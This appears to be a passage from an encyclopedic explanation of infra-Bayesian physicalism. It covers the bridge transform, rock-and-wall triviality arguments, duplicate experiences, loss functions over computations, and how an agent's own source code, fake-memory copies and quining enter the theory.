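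The stance also assumes that a computation's value does not depend on its material or location. Ogren says that it does not matter whether a person's computation runs in a human brain, on a supercomputer under Siberia or in the mind of the physicalist agent. If an AI predicts someone by working through everything that person would think and feel, the AI has run the person, and a loss function that penalises suffering will also penalise any suffering in the prediction. Alignment researchers call the problem of causing suffering in this way mindcrime. Ogren expects a physicalist agent to avoid it by using rougher methods of prediction that skip most of the computation.

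Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, tested this assumption with two worlds: a quantum world containing a computer that simulates a classical world, and a classical world containing a computer that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent's loss function can't really distinguish between them. The example slightly overstates the problem, because a computer can usually simulate only something smaller than the world that contains it. The first world would then realise a large quantum history and a small classical one, and the second world the reverse, so a loss function could depend on the difference in size. But the objection still applies to any two worlds that realise the same computations, and it will persuade anyone who wants trees to be real rather than simulated.

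Kosoy defends the claim by arguing that we might all be a simulation running inside quantum strings, and that learning this shouldn't change how much we like trees and happy people. The argument is persuasive for a discovery about what everything has always been made of, but less so when an agent can choose between growing a tree and simulating one. Simulated goods are an obvious loophole for an agent that finds them easier to produce.

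Finally, there has to be a fact about which computations a physical system runs. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and some think the only available answer is that it runs all of them.

### Rocks, walls and word processors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) warns that it is harder than it seems to state a principled difference between a calculator, which most people would say computes, and a rock, which they would say doesn't. On the simplest account, a system runs a program if some mapping pairs the system's successive physical states with the program's successive states. According to the philosopher Oron Shagrir, Hilary Putnam proved in 1988 that, on this account, every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. An open system is one whose boundary matter and energy can cross, such as a granite rock warmed by the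 sun, an example from CMS Notes' *Computing Machines and the Philosophy of Mind*. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. Searle made a similar claim in 1992, that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor.

Putnam's construction maps the rock's states to the states of an automaton. Suppose the automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B over four seconds. The rock is never in exactly the same microscopic state twice, so we can call its states in those four seconds r1, r2, r3 and r4. If "A" means "r1 or r3" and "B" means "r2 or r4", the rock goes from A to B to A to B, just as the automaton does. The same method works for much larger automata, including any that would count as a mind.

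Philosophers usually discuss this as a threat to computational theories of mind, because it gives a rock the same functional organisation as a person. It would be just as damaging to a computational theory of value. If every rock realises every happy life and every miserable one, then all universes with a rock in them are equally good, and a physicalist agent has no reason to do anything. Schweizer suggests that defenders of the computational theory of mind shouldn't worry, because Putnam's argument threatens a version of the theory they should reject anyway. Kosoy and Appel can't give this reply, because their loss function depends only on computations.

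Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's proof fails because its mapping reproduces only the states the rock actually went through. To implement a program, a system must also be one that would have moved to whatever state the program specifies if it had been in a different state or received a different input. Nothing about the rock supports these counterfactuals. Chalmers concedes that requiring them still lets too many systems qualify when the automaton has no inputs and no internal structure. He therefore also requires the program's state to consist of many components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, which is a very strong constraint.

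Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system implements, over a finite period, the *trace* of an automaton (its sequence of states in one particular run). Bishop then asks why transitions that never happen should affect what a system feels. If we know a robot's inputs in advance, we can delete, one at a time, the parts of its program that those inputs never reach. The robot's behavior and the events inside it stay the same throughout, but if counterfactuals matter, its experience must fade or disappear at some point in the deletions.

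### What the bridge transform requires instead

The bridge transform tests only whether the physical state depends on the program's output under a given hypothesis, so it doesn't look for a mapping. For example, a program might return 0 or 1, and a hypothesis might give the rock's microscopic states the same probabilities in either case. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then zero, so the upper probability that the program is unrealised is 1.

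Relabelling the rock's states cannot change this. A relabelling is a fixed rule that assigns a label to each physical state, and applying the same rule to two identical distributions gives two identical distributions. To make the labels match the program, Putnam's interpreter has to use one labelling if the output is 0 and another if it is 1. The interpreter's notes then depend on the output, so the transform counts the program as realised. This is the correct result, because the interpreter must have worked out what the program does.

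In this theory, running a program on a different input is a different computation, with its own entry in Γ. Deleting a branch that Bishop's robot never reaches therefore has no effect on whether the robot realises the run that takes place, and to this extent the theory agrees with Bishop. But the theory also relies on how the physical world would differ if the program gave a different output on the *same* input. A robot that engineers cut down by consulting an earlier run passes this test, because a different output would have led them to build a different robot, while a heap of junk that falls by chance into the same sequence of motions fails it. Two devices could therefore be physically identical from now on, and only one would count as carrying out the computation, because of how each came about. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on what is happening inside the robot will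 object to this as much as to Chalmers's account.

The test also requires the hypothesis to cover mathematically impossible situations. The laws of physics don't determine what a calculator would show if 7 × 9 were 42. A perverse hypothesis could link the rock's temperature to WordStar's output, and the rock would then count as running WordStar. Observation may never refute this hypothesis, because its predictions can match those of ordinary physics as long as WordStar gives its true output. Kosoy's answer on AXRP is to start from a prior that allows any such link, or none, and favours simple hypotheses. This resolves the rock case, because the link to WordStar makes the hypothesis more complex without explaining anything.

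The calculator is a harder case because the physics of its transistors implies that the screen will show 63 without reference to multiplication. If a hypothesis contains only the results of that physics, the screen shows 63 whatever value y assigns to the product, so the transform no longer requires the multiplication to be realised. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* sketches how a realistic hypothesis might avoid this. Γ would include programs that calculate physical quantities, such as one checking whether a particular digit in a quantum field calculation is 7, and the hypothesis would state its physics in terms of their outputs. The agent would also discard plainly inconsistent members of Γ, such as those in which the same digit is both 7 and 3. Mathematical relations between programs could then connect the physics of the transistors to the multiplication.

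It is hard to decide how much inconsistency the agent should discard. If it discards too little, the transistors have no connection to multiplication. If it discards everything inconsistent, only the true y is left, and every program counts as running. The paper also proposes that the link between an agent's program and the physical world should come from a "theory of origin", which it says has no formal definition yet.

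In an online discussion, one critic told Kosoy that taking the theory seriously seemed to require believing that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state. Kosoy replied that a philosophical claim should be judged by whether it supports an elegant mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other theories we trust. By that standard, the bridge transform does fairly well against Putnam and Searle, because their construction fails for any hypothesis that a sensible prior would favour. But the dispute is now about how to choose the prior instead of how to interpret the rock, and nobody has shown that favouring simpler hypotheses gives the right answer in general.

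A milder form of the triviality problem remains even with a good prior. Shagrir argues that some physical systems implement several automata at once, and that this undermines the thesis that running the right computation is enough for a mind. For example, suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high voltage means 1, the circuit computes AND, and if high voltage means 0, it computes OR. The bridge transform counts both programs as realised, because α records only which outputs physics fixes, and each of these outputs is a simple recoding of the other. If a happy life and a miserable one were recodings of each other in the same way, a universe that realised one would realise both, though it is unclear whether two such lives are possible.

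### Whether manifest facts are objective

Kosoy and Appel themselves raise a related problem. An agent that is certain of a fact about computations has to count it as manifest, as with the unplugged calculator. But certainty is a feature of the agent's knowledge, so which computations are running seems to depend on the agent.

Kosoy and Appel respond that an agent who has learned the product is itself a part of the universe that depends on the product, so a second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist has to agree. They conclude that manifest facts may be objective in some sense after all.

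The argument works well in ordinary cases. Suppose Alice has worked out the product and Bob hasn't. If Bob knows that Alice has the answer in her head, he also counts the multiplication as realised. If he has never heard of Alice, they will disagree, but only because Bob is missing a fact about the physical world.

The argument fails if Alice never worked anything out. Suppose her hypotheses assume from the start that some long program returns 0, and this happens to be correct. She would have believed it whatever the program returned, so Bob can know everything about her brain and still find nothing physical that depends on the output. Alice counts the program as realised and Bob does not, although they agree about every physical fact. Kosoy and Appel's argument concerns a hypothesis that the agent has *learned*, which arguably excludes this case. But every prior includes assumptions, and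 an agent that discards inconsistent members of Γ before seeing any evidence is in a similar position to Alice.

Disagreements like this matter because the loss depends on α. An AI and its user could have the same loss function and still want different things if they disagree about which programs are running. Kosoy conjectures on AXRP that physicalist agents in the same universe satisfy something like Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that people who share a prior cannot knowingly continue to disagree. Physicalist agents might share a prior in the relevant sense, whereas Cartesian agents don't, because each describes the world from its own point of view. The conjecture has not been proven so far.

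### Two copies of one happy life

Let p be a program that simulates a happy life. Suppose one computer runs p in one universe and two computers run it in another. Physics fixes the output of p in both universes, and the second computer adds no new fact about any computation. The set α is therefore the same in both, and so is the loss, which means that two exact copies of a happy life count the same as one.

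A second computer can still be useful as a backup. Suppose each computer independently works with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays blank, and the agent's loss is 0 if the universe runs p and 1 if it doesn't. With one computer, the highest expected loss is 0.4. With two, it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the probability that both stay blank. Someone who thinks every copy adds value would instead expect 0.6 happy lives with one computer and 1.2 with two.

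The rule applies only to exact copies of the whole computation that the agent values. An agent may count two slightly different lives as two, or as little more than one. Kosoy also allows an agent to count exact duplicates if they are parts of a larger computation. For instance, if the agent values a simulation of a whole town, then a town with two identical residents and a town with one are different histories, and the loss function can assign a lower loss to the first. A duplicate of the entire town, however, adds no value. Whether a duplicate life has value therefore depends on how much of its surroundings the programmer included in the definition, which seems like the wrong basis for settling a moral question.

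Kosoy defends the rule by arguing that the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers running an AI in different rooms seem to be two copies, and presumably remain two if someone moves them into the same room. It is unclear whether there are still two copies if a single machine replaces the servers and computes every byte twice to guard against errors caused by cosmic rays. A computer with thicker wires raises the same question, and there is no obvious place to draw the line.

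Nick Bostrom takes the opposite view in his 2006 paper on brain duplication, *Quantity of Experience*, arguing that two brains in identical states have two experiences, even if the experiences are exactly alike. He accepts that there are cases between one and two, and concludes that the number of experiences can be a fraction. This is a reasonable answer to the thick wires case, since two heaps of sand can merge gradually into one and it still makes sense to say that there were two at the start.

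Bostrom also considers a universe so large that every possible human brain state occurs somewhere in it. If identical experiences count only once, nobody there can create or prevent an experience, because a duplicate always exists elsewhere, and torturing someone would not change the amount of suffering.

A physicalist agent has to accept this conclusion. In a universe that runs every program, α always contains only the true y, and nothing the agent does can change its loss. Kosoy and Appel point out that such hypotheses have little influence on the agent's choices, because everything happens whatever it does. If the agent gives such a universe a weight of 0.99, the remaining 0.01 determines how it acts. It would still prevent torture, but only because the universe might be small, and if it became certain that the universe was large, it would stop caring. This seems harder to accept than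 Bostrom's fractional experiences.

### Good and bad branches

The question of copies is harder to avoid in quantum mechanics, because observers split all the time under the many-worlds interpretation. On AXRP, Kosoy expected physicalism to need no multiverse and to have only one copy of everything, except in certain strange experiments. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics* tests this claim in a small model, where the agent measures a single quantum bit and has two possible actions. The claim is false in this model, because copies of the agent that have seen different results can both be realised. The paper therefore describes infra-Bayesian physicalism as a form of many-worlds, but suggests that the single-copy claim might hold in the limit as the number of possible actions grows.

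The paper also compares how Copenhagen and physicalist agents value branches. On the Copenhagen interpretation, each measurement has one result with a definite probability, and an agent weights its losses by those probabilities. The physicalist agent follows the 2021 rule that its loss is that of its best-off copy, so when a good branch and a bad branch are both realised, only the good one counts. For any policy, its expected loss is never higher than the Copenhagen figure and sometimes lower. If its expected loss for an even quantum gamble between losses of 0 and 1 is below one half, it will choose the gamble over a certain loss of one half, while a Copenhagen agent would be indifferent.

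The difference mostly disappears over long periods. If the agent can get from any situation to any other, and its losses add up over many steps, then the lowest average losses under the two interpretations converge. If the first measurement leads irreversibly to either a good future or a bad one, the physicalist agent typically gives the good future more weight than its quantum probability. Even then, both interpretations lead to the same policies in the long run, so the agent is more optimistic without acting very differently. Ogren notes that several of the paper's proofs rely on the monotonicity principle, so this optimism may not hold in the 2025 version of the theory.

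## What the loss function takes as input

A physicalist agent's loss function L assigns a number to each pair (y, α), where y is an assignment of outputs to programs and α is the set of assignments that physics allows. The set α must contain y. Everything the agent cares about must be represented in y or α.

### A red room and a green room

Kosoy's smallest example is an agent that cares about only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent has no memory, so it can't experience going from one room to the other. Kosoy uses R for the program that runs the agent's source code to work out what the agent does when it sees a red room, and G for the program that does the same for a green room. The agent is in a red room if the universe runs R.

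In the version Kosoy described to Filan on AXRP, the agent decides which arm to lift. Let 0 mean the left arm and 1 the right, and write y as two digits, R's output followed by G's. Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. For each y, the set α must contain y and may contain or omit each of the other three, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets. L is therefore defined on 4 × 8 = 32 pairs, and a loss function for this agent is a table of 32 numbers.

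Suppose y is 01, so the agent lifts its left arm in a red room and its right arm in a green one. There are four possibilities for which programs the universe runs:

| Programs running | α when y is 01 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | {00, 01, 10, 11} | 1 |
| Only R | {00, 01} | 0.6 |
| Only G | {01, 11} | 0.3 |
| Both | {01} | 0.3 |

Physics fixes the first digit as 0 and leaves the second open if only R runs, and it fixes the second as 1 and leaves the first open if only G runs. The sets depend on y, so if y were 10, "only R" would be {10, 11}. The losses in the last column are one possible choice, for an agent that likes green rooms more than red ones and gains nothing from a red room if it also gets a green one.

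### Facts that are not lists of programs

Each of the four values of y has four rows like these, which account for 16 of the 32 pairs. In the other 16, physics constrains the outputs in a way that no list of running programs can express.

For example, suppose an engineer reads the agent's source code and sees that it never uses the colour of the walls. She writes down that the agent would lift the same arm in both rooms, without working out which arm. If nothing else in the universe depends on the two programs, α is {00, 11}. Neither program is realised, because each outputs 0 in one member of α and 1 in the other, but physics does determine that their outputs match.

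The two programs are now entangled. If someone builds a red room and the agent lifts its left arm there, α shrinks to {00}. This also fixes G's output, so the universe counts as running G even though nobody has built a green room. An agent that wanted to be in a green room would treat this as success.

This happens because a program is realised whenever physics fixes its output, by any means. Physics can easily fix a choice between two arms without producing the agent's experience. The obvious remedy is to use programs with much more detailed outputs. Ogren's example is a program that outputs a person's exact response to being kissed in a thunderstorm. Someone who hates getting wet can predict that the kiss would be unpleasant, which rules out many outputs but leaves many others. The program stays unrealised until something in the universe depends on the exact response.

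Physics can also fix part of a single program's output. Suppose a program P outputs 0, 1 or 2, and a machine runs a second program, Q, if and only if P's output is 0. If the machine doesn't run Q, physics has ruled out 0 but may leave both 1 and 2 open. For the 2025 version of the theory, Ogren proves in general that physics settles whether P outputs 0 under any hypothesis on which Q runs exactly when P outputs 0. If P had only two possible outputs, settling this question would realise P completely.

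A similar case in the two-room example is an alarm that sounds only if both outputs are 1. If the alarm sounds, α is {11} and both programs are realised. If it stays silent, α is {00, 01, 10} and neither program is realised.

Whoever writes the loss function has to decide how to score such partial facts. The simplest rule counts a program only if physics fixes its whole output, so {00, 11} gets the same loss as "neither". Kosoy and Appel's constructions use this all-or-nothing test. Oddly, if physics fixes all but the last of a program's million output digits, the program counts the same as one that nothing in the universe depends on. A loss function may give partial credit instead, but whoever writes it then needs a way to judge how much of an experience has happened when physics leaves several versions of it open.

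A realistic agent has too many pairs for anyone to make these decisions one at a time. Three programs with one-bit outputs give 1,024 pairs, and five give more than 68 billion. In practice, then, a loss function has to be a rule that computes a number from y and α.

### Why the function needs both parts

If the loss function depended only on y, the agent would have preferences about mathematics but none about which experiences occur. The agent's code lifts the left arm in response to a red room whether or not a red room exists, so building one would not change y.

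The loss function takes y as well as α because y supplies the outputs that physics leaves open. If physics fixes a program's output, that output is the same in every member of α, so it can be read from α alone. From the set {01}, for example, we can tell that both programs run and which arm the agent lifts in each room.

For most programs, caring about these outputs has no effect on what the agent does. An agent might prefer that some enormous number be prime, but it can't make the number prime. The agent's own programs are different because the agent chooses their outputs. Suppose there are no rooms of either colour, so α contains all four members of Γ. The pair with y = 01 and the pair with y = 10 then differ only in which arm the agent would have lifted in rooms that don't exist. Some people seem to have preferences about what they would do in situations that never arise. Someone might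 want to be the kind of person who would run into a burning building to save a child, even if no building near them ever catches fire.

In later notes on how physicalist agents could learn, Kosoy uses a loss function that depends only on α and on how much computing time the agent has had. Including y would make the agent's choices matter even in universes where the agent doesn't exist, which would complicate the definition of successful learning. The theory still needs y elsewhere. For instance, the agent considers a policy by looking only at pairs in which y agrees with the policy. But the loss functions people are likely to want probably depend mostly on α.

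### Scoring one hypothesis

After the bridge transform, the agent's belief is an ultracontribution over the 32 pairs. The belief's score is the highest expected loss of any contribution in the ultracontribution.

For example, suppose a builder will toss a fair coin and then follow one of two plans. Under the first plan, the builder always puts the agent in a red room and, if the coin lands heads, runs a copy of it in a green room as well. Under the second, the agent gets both rooms on heads and neither on tails. The agent assigns no probabilities to the plans. With the losses in the table, the two contributions give:

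- **First plan:** half the weight is on "only R" and half on "both", so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.
- **Second plan:** half the weight is on "both" and half on "neither", so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65.

The agent scores the hypothesis at 0.65. A Bayesian who thought the plans equally likely would score it at 0.55.

An ultracontribution must also contain every mixture of these two contributions, but a mixture's expected loss lies between 0.45 and 0.65. The swapping condition in the bridge transform adds more contributions by changing y or deleting weight. Neither change can raise the score here, because the losses are never negative and depend only on which programs run. The 2021 transform also adds contributions in which more facts are manifest. These can't raise the score either, because no loss in the table goes up when another program runs.

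Because only the highest expected loss counts, the agent is indifferent to some improvements that a Bayesian would want. If the builder changed the first plan so that the agent always got both rooms, that plan's expected loss would fall to 0.3, but the score would stay at 0.65. Adding a red room on tails to the second plan, however, would reduce the score to 0.45.

### The same goal in two different agents

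If a thermostat and a drone are Cartesian agents, their reward functions can't be compared without a translation, because the thermostat's takes temperatures and switch positions as input and the drone's takes images and rotor speeds.

Two physicalist agents, by contrast, can have identical loss functions. The table for the red and green rooms doesn't include sensors or motors, so a thermostat, a drone and a person could all use the same 32 numbers. They only need a shared Γ that includes every program any of them cares about.

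Ogren argues that researchers need a definition of shared goals even to state the alignment problem formally. If loss functions have a common domain, researchers can say that the AI and the user have the same goal if they have the same L. The AI would still have to learn the user's L, which is arguably harder than defining shared goals.

Having the same loss function is also different from fitting the same description. Suppose Alice wants to be in a green room. In her loss function, G is the program that runs *her* source code on the sight of a green room. If her AI adopts this function unchanged, it will want Alice to be in a green room and won't care about the colour of its own surroundings. If it adopts the sentence "I want to be in a green room" and applies it to its own code, it has a different loss function and may compete with Alice for the room. Designers will usually want the AI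 to adopt Alice's function unchanged.

Two agents can have the same preferences even if their loss functions assign different numbers. Doubling every loss doubles every score and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Adding a constant to every loss can change which of two policies looks better, which would not happen for a Bayesian. When a contribution's total weight is less than one, its expected loss increases by only part of the constant.

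### What the pair leaves out

In the discussion of the 2021 publication, a reader suggested building a loss function by giving each computation a value and summing these values over all of space and time. Kosoy replied that space and time are the wrong parameters because they belong to the physical state.

The date on which the agent sees the red room therefore makes no difference. Whether the universe runs R this afternoon or a thousand years from now, α is the same. A loss function on (y, α) can't refer to dates directly, even though many people would rather have a good experience soon than much later, and economic models routinely discount future benefits.

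The loss function L can refer to time and place indirectly, through computations. Suppose an agent is in a red room with a clock on the wall. Its source code receives a different input at nine o'clock than at noon. The code with each input counts as a separate program, so L can treat the two differently. The loss then depends on the time the clock shows, which may be wrong. Similarly, an agent that cares whether two people live next door to each other can value a simulation of their street, but it can't care about the physical distance between two computers that simulate them separately.

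The pair also omits how a program arrives at its output. If two programs always give the same output and the agent's hypotheses take this into account, the universe counts as running both or neither. So a loss function can't favour a slow method over a shortcut that produces the same result. Someone who thinks the steps of a person's reasoning matter as well as the conclusion has to define the loss over programs that output those steps.

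Filan also asked on AXRP about an agent who wants chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy answered that physicalist agents can't, in some sense, have this preference. The qualification is reasonable because L can depend on whether the universe runs a classical simulation of a chair or a quantum simulation of a sofa. But if a universe runs both, as the nested quantum and classical worlds do, L can't depend on whether the underlying physics is classical or quantum.

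## How the agent's own source code enters

Both programs in Kosoy's example of the red and green rooms run the agent's own code, each on a different input. Kosoy and Appel write G for that code as a whole, although in the example G stood only for the green-room program. G(h) is the computation of what the agent does after a history h, the sequence of its actions and observations so far. Under physicalism, a hypothesis doesn't have to mark where the agent is, or even contain the agent. But G still has a special role, because the agent needs it to work out what would happen if it behaved differently, and may also need it to state what it wants.

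A policy π assigns an action to every history. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations, and acts three times, the first time before it has seen anything. There are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories after which it might have to act, and 2^21 policies, or about two million. The set of programs has to include G(h) for all 21 histories. Each computational universe y assigns an output to each of these programs, so it contains a complete policy for the agent, along with the outputs of all the other programs. If there are more actions than output symbols, several programs can together encode one action. For example, three one-bit programs are enough for eight actions.

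### What it means to act differently

A Cartesian agent compares its options by feeding different actions into its model of the environment. A physicalist agent can't do this because its model has no input for actions. Its action is the output of a fixed program, which is a mathematical fact like the product of 7 and 9. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this difficulty with Emmy.

Kosoy and Appel use the same step that an infra-Bayesian agent uses to consider only the case of rain. To suppose that it follows π, the agent keeps only the contributions that put no weight on pairs (y, α) in which G departs from π, then takes the highest expected loss among them.

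This only works if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour. Suppose an agent can press a left button, for a loss of 5, or a right button, for a loss of 10. If it is totally uncertain which action G will output, each supposition keeps a full weight of one, so the scores are 5 and 10 and the agent presses left. If it instead has ordinary probabilities, 0.99 for left and 0.01 for right, supposing that it presses right leaves a weight of only 0.01. The agent doesn't rescale, so the score for right is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while the score for left is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. The agent then presses right, the worse button, because it was nearly certain that it would press left. A physicalist agent therefore has to know its code while having no probabilities for what the code will do.

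If we suppose that G(h) has a certain output, it has that output everywhere it is computed, including in any copy of the agent and in any machine that predicts the agent. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren identifies this as functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes it. The better-known causal decision theory considers only what the agent's own act causes. Ogren argues that using causal decision theory here would make the formalism considerably more complicated, because it would require a definition of "time" or "cause".

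### Copies with fake memories

The simplest way to define "the agent follows π" is to require G(h) = π(h) for every history h. Kosoy and Appel call this the naive version. It makes the agent responsible for every copy of itself, including copies that someone starts up with false memories.

To see the trouble this causes, consider an agent that always looks at a signal light before pressing one of two buttons. In the ordinary hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.8, the light is equally likely to be blue or orange. Blue means that left is correct and orange means that right is correct, and the wrong button costs 1. In the other hypothesis, with a weight of 0.2, the agent never looks at anything. A prankster runs G on the memory of having looked and seen blue, in a room where pressing left costs 10 and pressing right costs nothing. (These losses are due to valuable programs that stop running,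 so the loss function can register them.)

| Button after "looked, saw blue" | Ordinary hypothesis | Prankster, naive | Total, naive | Prankster, fair | Total, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 |

Under the naive version, the agent can't use the evidence from the light. Right has the lower total, so the agent presses right even after seeing that left is correct.

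Kosoy and Appel's fair version requires G(h) = π(h) only for histories that pass two tests, given a pair (y, α):

- At every earlier step of h, G takes the remembered action in every member of α.
- The history h is the beginning of some destiny (a history that runs to the final time step) that is consistent with y about what the agent's computer reports.

The words "every member of α" mean that physics fixes what G does at the earlier steps, so the universe has computed those steps. In the prankster's world, physics depends on how G responds to the fake memory but not on whether G would have looked at the light, so G looks in some members of α and not in others. The history therefore fails the first test, and the agent's policy doesn't restrict how the copy responds. The agent assumes the worst response, which is left, and this adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the total under every policy. The prankster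 therefore no longer affects the comparison between policies, and the agent presses left.

By the agent's own prior, the fair policy has an expected loss of 2, compared with 0.4 for the naive policy. Someone who thinks an agent should choose the policy with the lowest expected loss will therefore prefer the naive one. With these stakes, the naive agent still trusts its memory and presses left as long as the prankster's weight is below about 0.05.

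Kosoy and Appel reject the naive version because it rules out any general guarantee that the agent will learn. Whatever the agent remembers, some hypothesis contains a copy that wakes up with exactly those memories, all of them false, and if the stakes there are high enough, that copy determines the policy. In later notes on learning, Kosoy defends a similar departure from minimizing expected loss by arguing that it is fair to judge an agent by its decisions, not by side effects of how it reaches them. That principle explains some of the exclusions better than others. The copy with false memories does make a decision with consequences, so the case for ignoring that copy rests mainly on the need to learn.

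### What counts as a real memory

On AXRP, Kosoy described the first test as requiring logical, not physical, continuity. An agent that goes under general anaesthetic and wakes up with its sequence of actions and observations intact has a continuous history, because the gap doesn't appear in the sequence. The test excludes a history if the universe never ran the agent on some earlier part of it. It also excludes memories of an action that the agent would not have taken.

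The test doesn't check whether the observations were faked. If someone simulates the agent step by step and feeds it pictures of a red room, every step is computed and every remembered action is genuine, so the history counts as real. This fits the rest of the theory, in which seeing a red room means only that the universe runs G on that input. An agent can protect itself from deception only through its hypotheses about who might be sending it pictures.

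The test also admits some copies that exist only in someone's prediction. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the coin lands tails, and Omega works out whether the AI would have paid on heads by computing G's response to a history ending in "heads". The test concerns only the AI's earlier steps, which really took place, so this history passes even though the coin landed tails. The AI's policy therefore governs Omega's prediction, and the AI still has a reason to pay. Kosoy and Appel leave the general relation between fairness and such puzzles to future work.

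The second test concerns the computer on which the agent can run experiments. If the agent asks for 7 × 9 and the screen shows 42, the history is consistent only with y in which the product is 42. In a pair where y gives the product as 63, the history fails the test, and the agent takes no responsibility for what it does next. The test lets the agent trust the results it sees, which it must do to learn from them, but it also prevents the agent from planning for a faulty computer. After the agent sees 42, its choice matters only in computational universes where 42 is right. If its hypotheses have already excluded those universes, it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

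Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative. When they published it, they had one result in its favour, which is that whether a pair (y, α) counts as following π depends only on what π does after histories that π itself could produce. This holds because every earlier part of a history that passes the tests also passes them. The fair condition therefore requires G to follow π at each of those earlier points, and the first test requires G to take the remembered actions there, so π prescribes the remembered actions. Under the naive version, by contrast, two policies that always look at the light can differ in value because of what they would do after not looking.

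They hoped that theorems about learning would provide stronger support. Kosoy sketched a simple one on AXRP: if an experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, and the agent loses almost nothing by running it, then the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for a computation that the agent can run without loss. The 2021 publication proved neither result, and in 2025 Ogren still described the link to learning theory as the biggest gap. He also notes that formal guarantees require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, which the fair definition builds into the choice of policy.

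### The loss of a policy

Let C(π) be the set of pairs (y, α) in which G follows π on every history that passes both tests. Let ζ be the agent's prior, which gives hypothesis Θᵢ the weight ζ(i). In slightly simplified notation, the loss of a policy is:

L_pol(π, ζ) = the highest expected L under any contribution in Σᵢ ζ(i) Br(Θᵢ) that puts all its weight on C(π)

The sum is a mixture of the transformed hypotheses, weighted by prior, with their physical states removed. The agent then discards every contribution that puts weight outside C(π) and takes the worst-case loss among the rest. The best policy is the one with the lowest worst-case loss.

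The formula has no term for what the agent has seen. Kosoy calls the formalism updateless because the agent chooses a whole policy in advance instead of revising its beliefs as it observes more. Evidence still matters, because π(h) affects the loss only through hypotheses in which something depends on how G responds to h. When the agent chooses what to do after seeing a red room, hypotheses in which nobody ever runs it on a red room add the same amount to the loss of every option.

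The agent's existence becomes evidence in the same way. Suppose hypotheses A and B have equal prior weight, and the agent exists with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. Under A, the loss is 0 if the agent exists and presses left, and 1 otherwise. Under B, the loss is 0 if the agent exists and presses right, and 1 otherwise. A policy of pressing left has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, and a policy of pressing right has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The agent acts as though A were nine times as likely as B, although their prior weights are equal. Ogren describes this as the source code having more influence under hypotheses where it is more likely to run.

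Kosoy and Appel also check the formula against the Cartesian theory. For a loss function they construct for selfish agents, the physicalist loss of a policy equals its ordinary Cartesian loss if there is a boundary between agent and environment and nobody simulates the agent on histories other than its own. This check is reassuring but limited, because it leaves out the cases that motivated the fair definition.

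### "My happiness" and "Alice's happiness"

So far G, the agent's source code, has only determined what following a policy means. Kosoy and Appel also let the goal depend on G by adding it as an input to the loss function, which becomes L(G, y, α).

A goal such as "Alice's happiness" does not depend on the first input, while "my happiness" uses it to determine which programs matter. Two agents that both want "my happiness" share a function of three inputs, but filling in their own code gives them different functions of (y, α). If Alice and her AI both have this goal, they could end up competing for the green room.

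The extra input is useful when designers compare programs instead of policies. Suppose they want to know whether G₁ or G₂ is better at making itself happy. Each must be scored by its own experiences, but a loss function written specifically for G₁'s code would give G₂ no credit for G₂'s experiences. With the extra input, the code affects the score both through the loss function and by determining C(π).

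A goal can refer to G without being selfish. "The happiness of whoever built me" refers to a different person for each AI, but it need not give any weight to the AI's own experiences. Designers might want such a goal if they can't describe the user's source code directly, though what the AI pursues would then depend entirely on how it identifies its builder.

### How a program can know its own code

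Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent has access to its source code. A program can't contain a full copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Programmers avoid this with a quine, which *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes* (Chandra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines as a deterministic program that prints itself.

The trick also works in English, as in this instruction: Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. The quoted part describes only one half of the text, and the other half is an instruction for rebuilding the whole from it. An agent can rebuild its own source code in the same way and store it in memory instead of printing it. The quoted part must also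 contain the rest of the agent's program, including its prior and its search procedure, so this roughly doubles the program's length.

The agent can use its exact source code to look for itself in a hypothesis while remaining uncertain about its own choice, because having the code doesn't tell it what the code will output. If it tried to find out by running itself on its current history, that run would reach the same point and start another, and none of them would finish.

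Quining also helps with a circularity in the idea of a perfect physicalist agent. The best policy depends on G, which determines C(π) and sometimes the loss function. If a designer finds the best policy for G and writes a new program to carry it out, the new program has different code, and a different policy may be best for it. Partly for this reason, Kosoy and Appel see no obvious physicalist counterpart to AIXI. A program that quines can instead search for a nearly optimal policy for its own code, which stays the same whatever the search finds. Kosoy and Appel expect to be able to prove that such a program can get arbitrarily close to the best loss, once they have written out a version of the theory with no final time step.

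In a note on quining, Kosoy points out that many programs can satisfy the same self-referential description. Each version of the agent reasons about the consequences of its own source code, so the theory's advice is not unique. Kosoy suggests that this could be an advantage. In two puzzles, Dai's three-player prisoner's dilemma and the "anti-Newcomb problem", one version of the agent does worse than causal decision theory, but another might do equally well.

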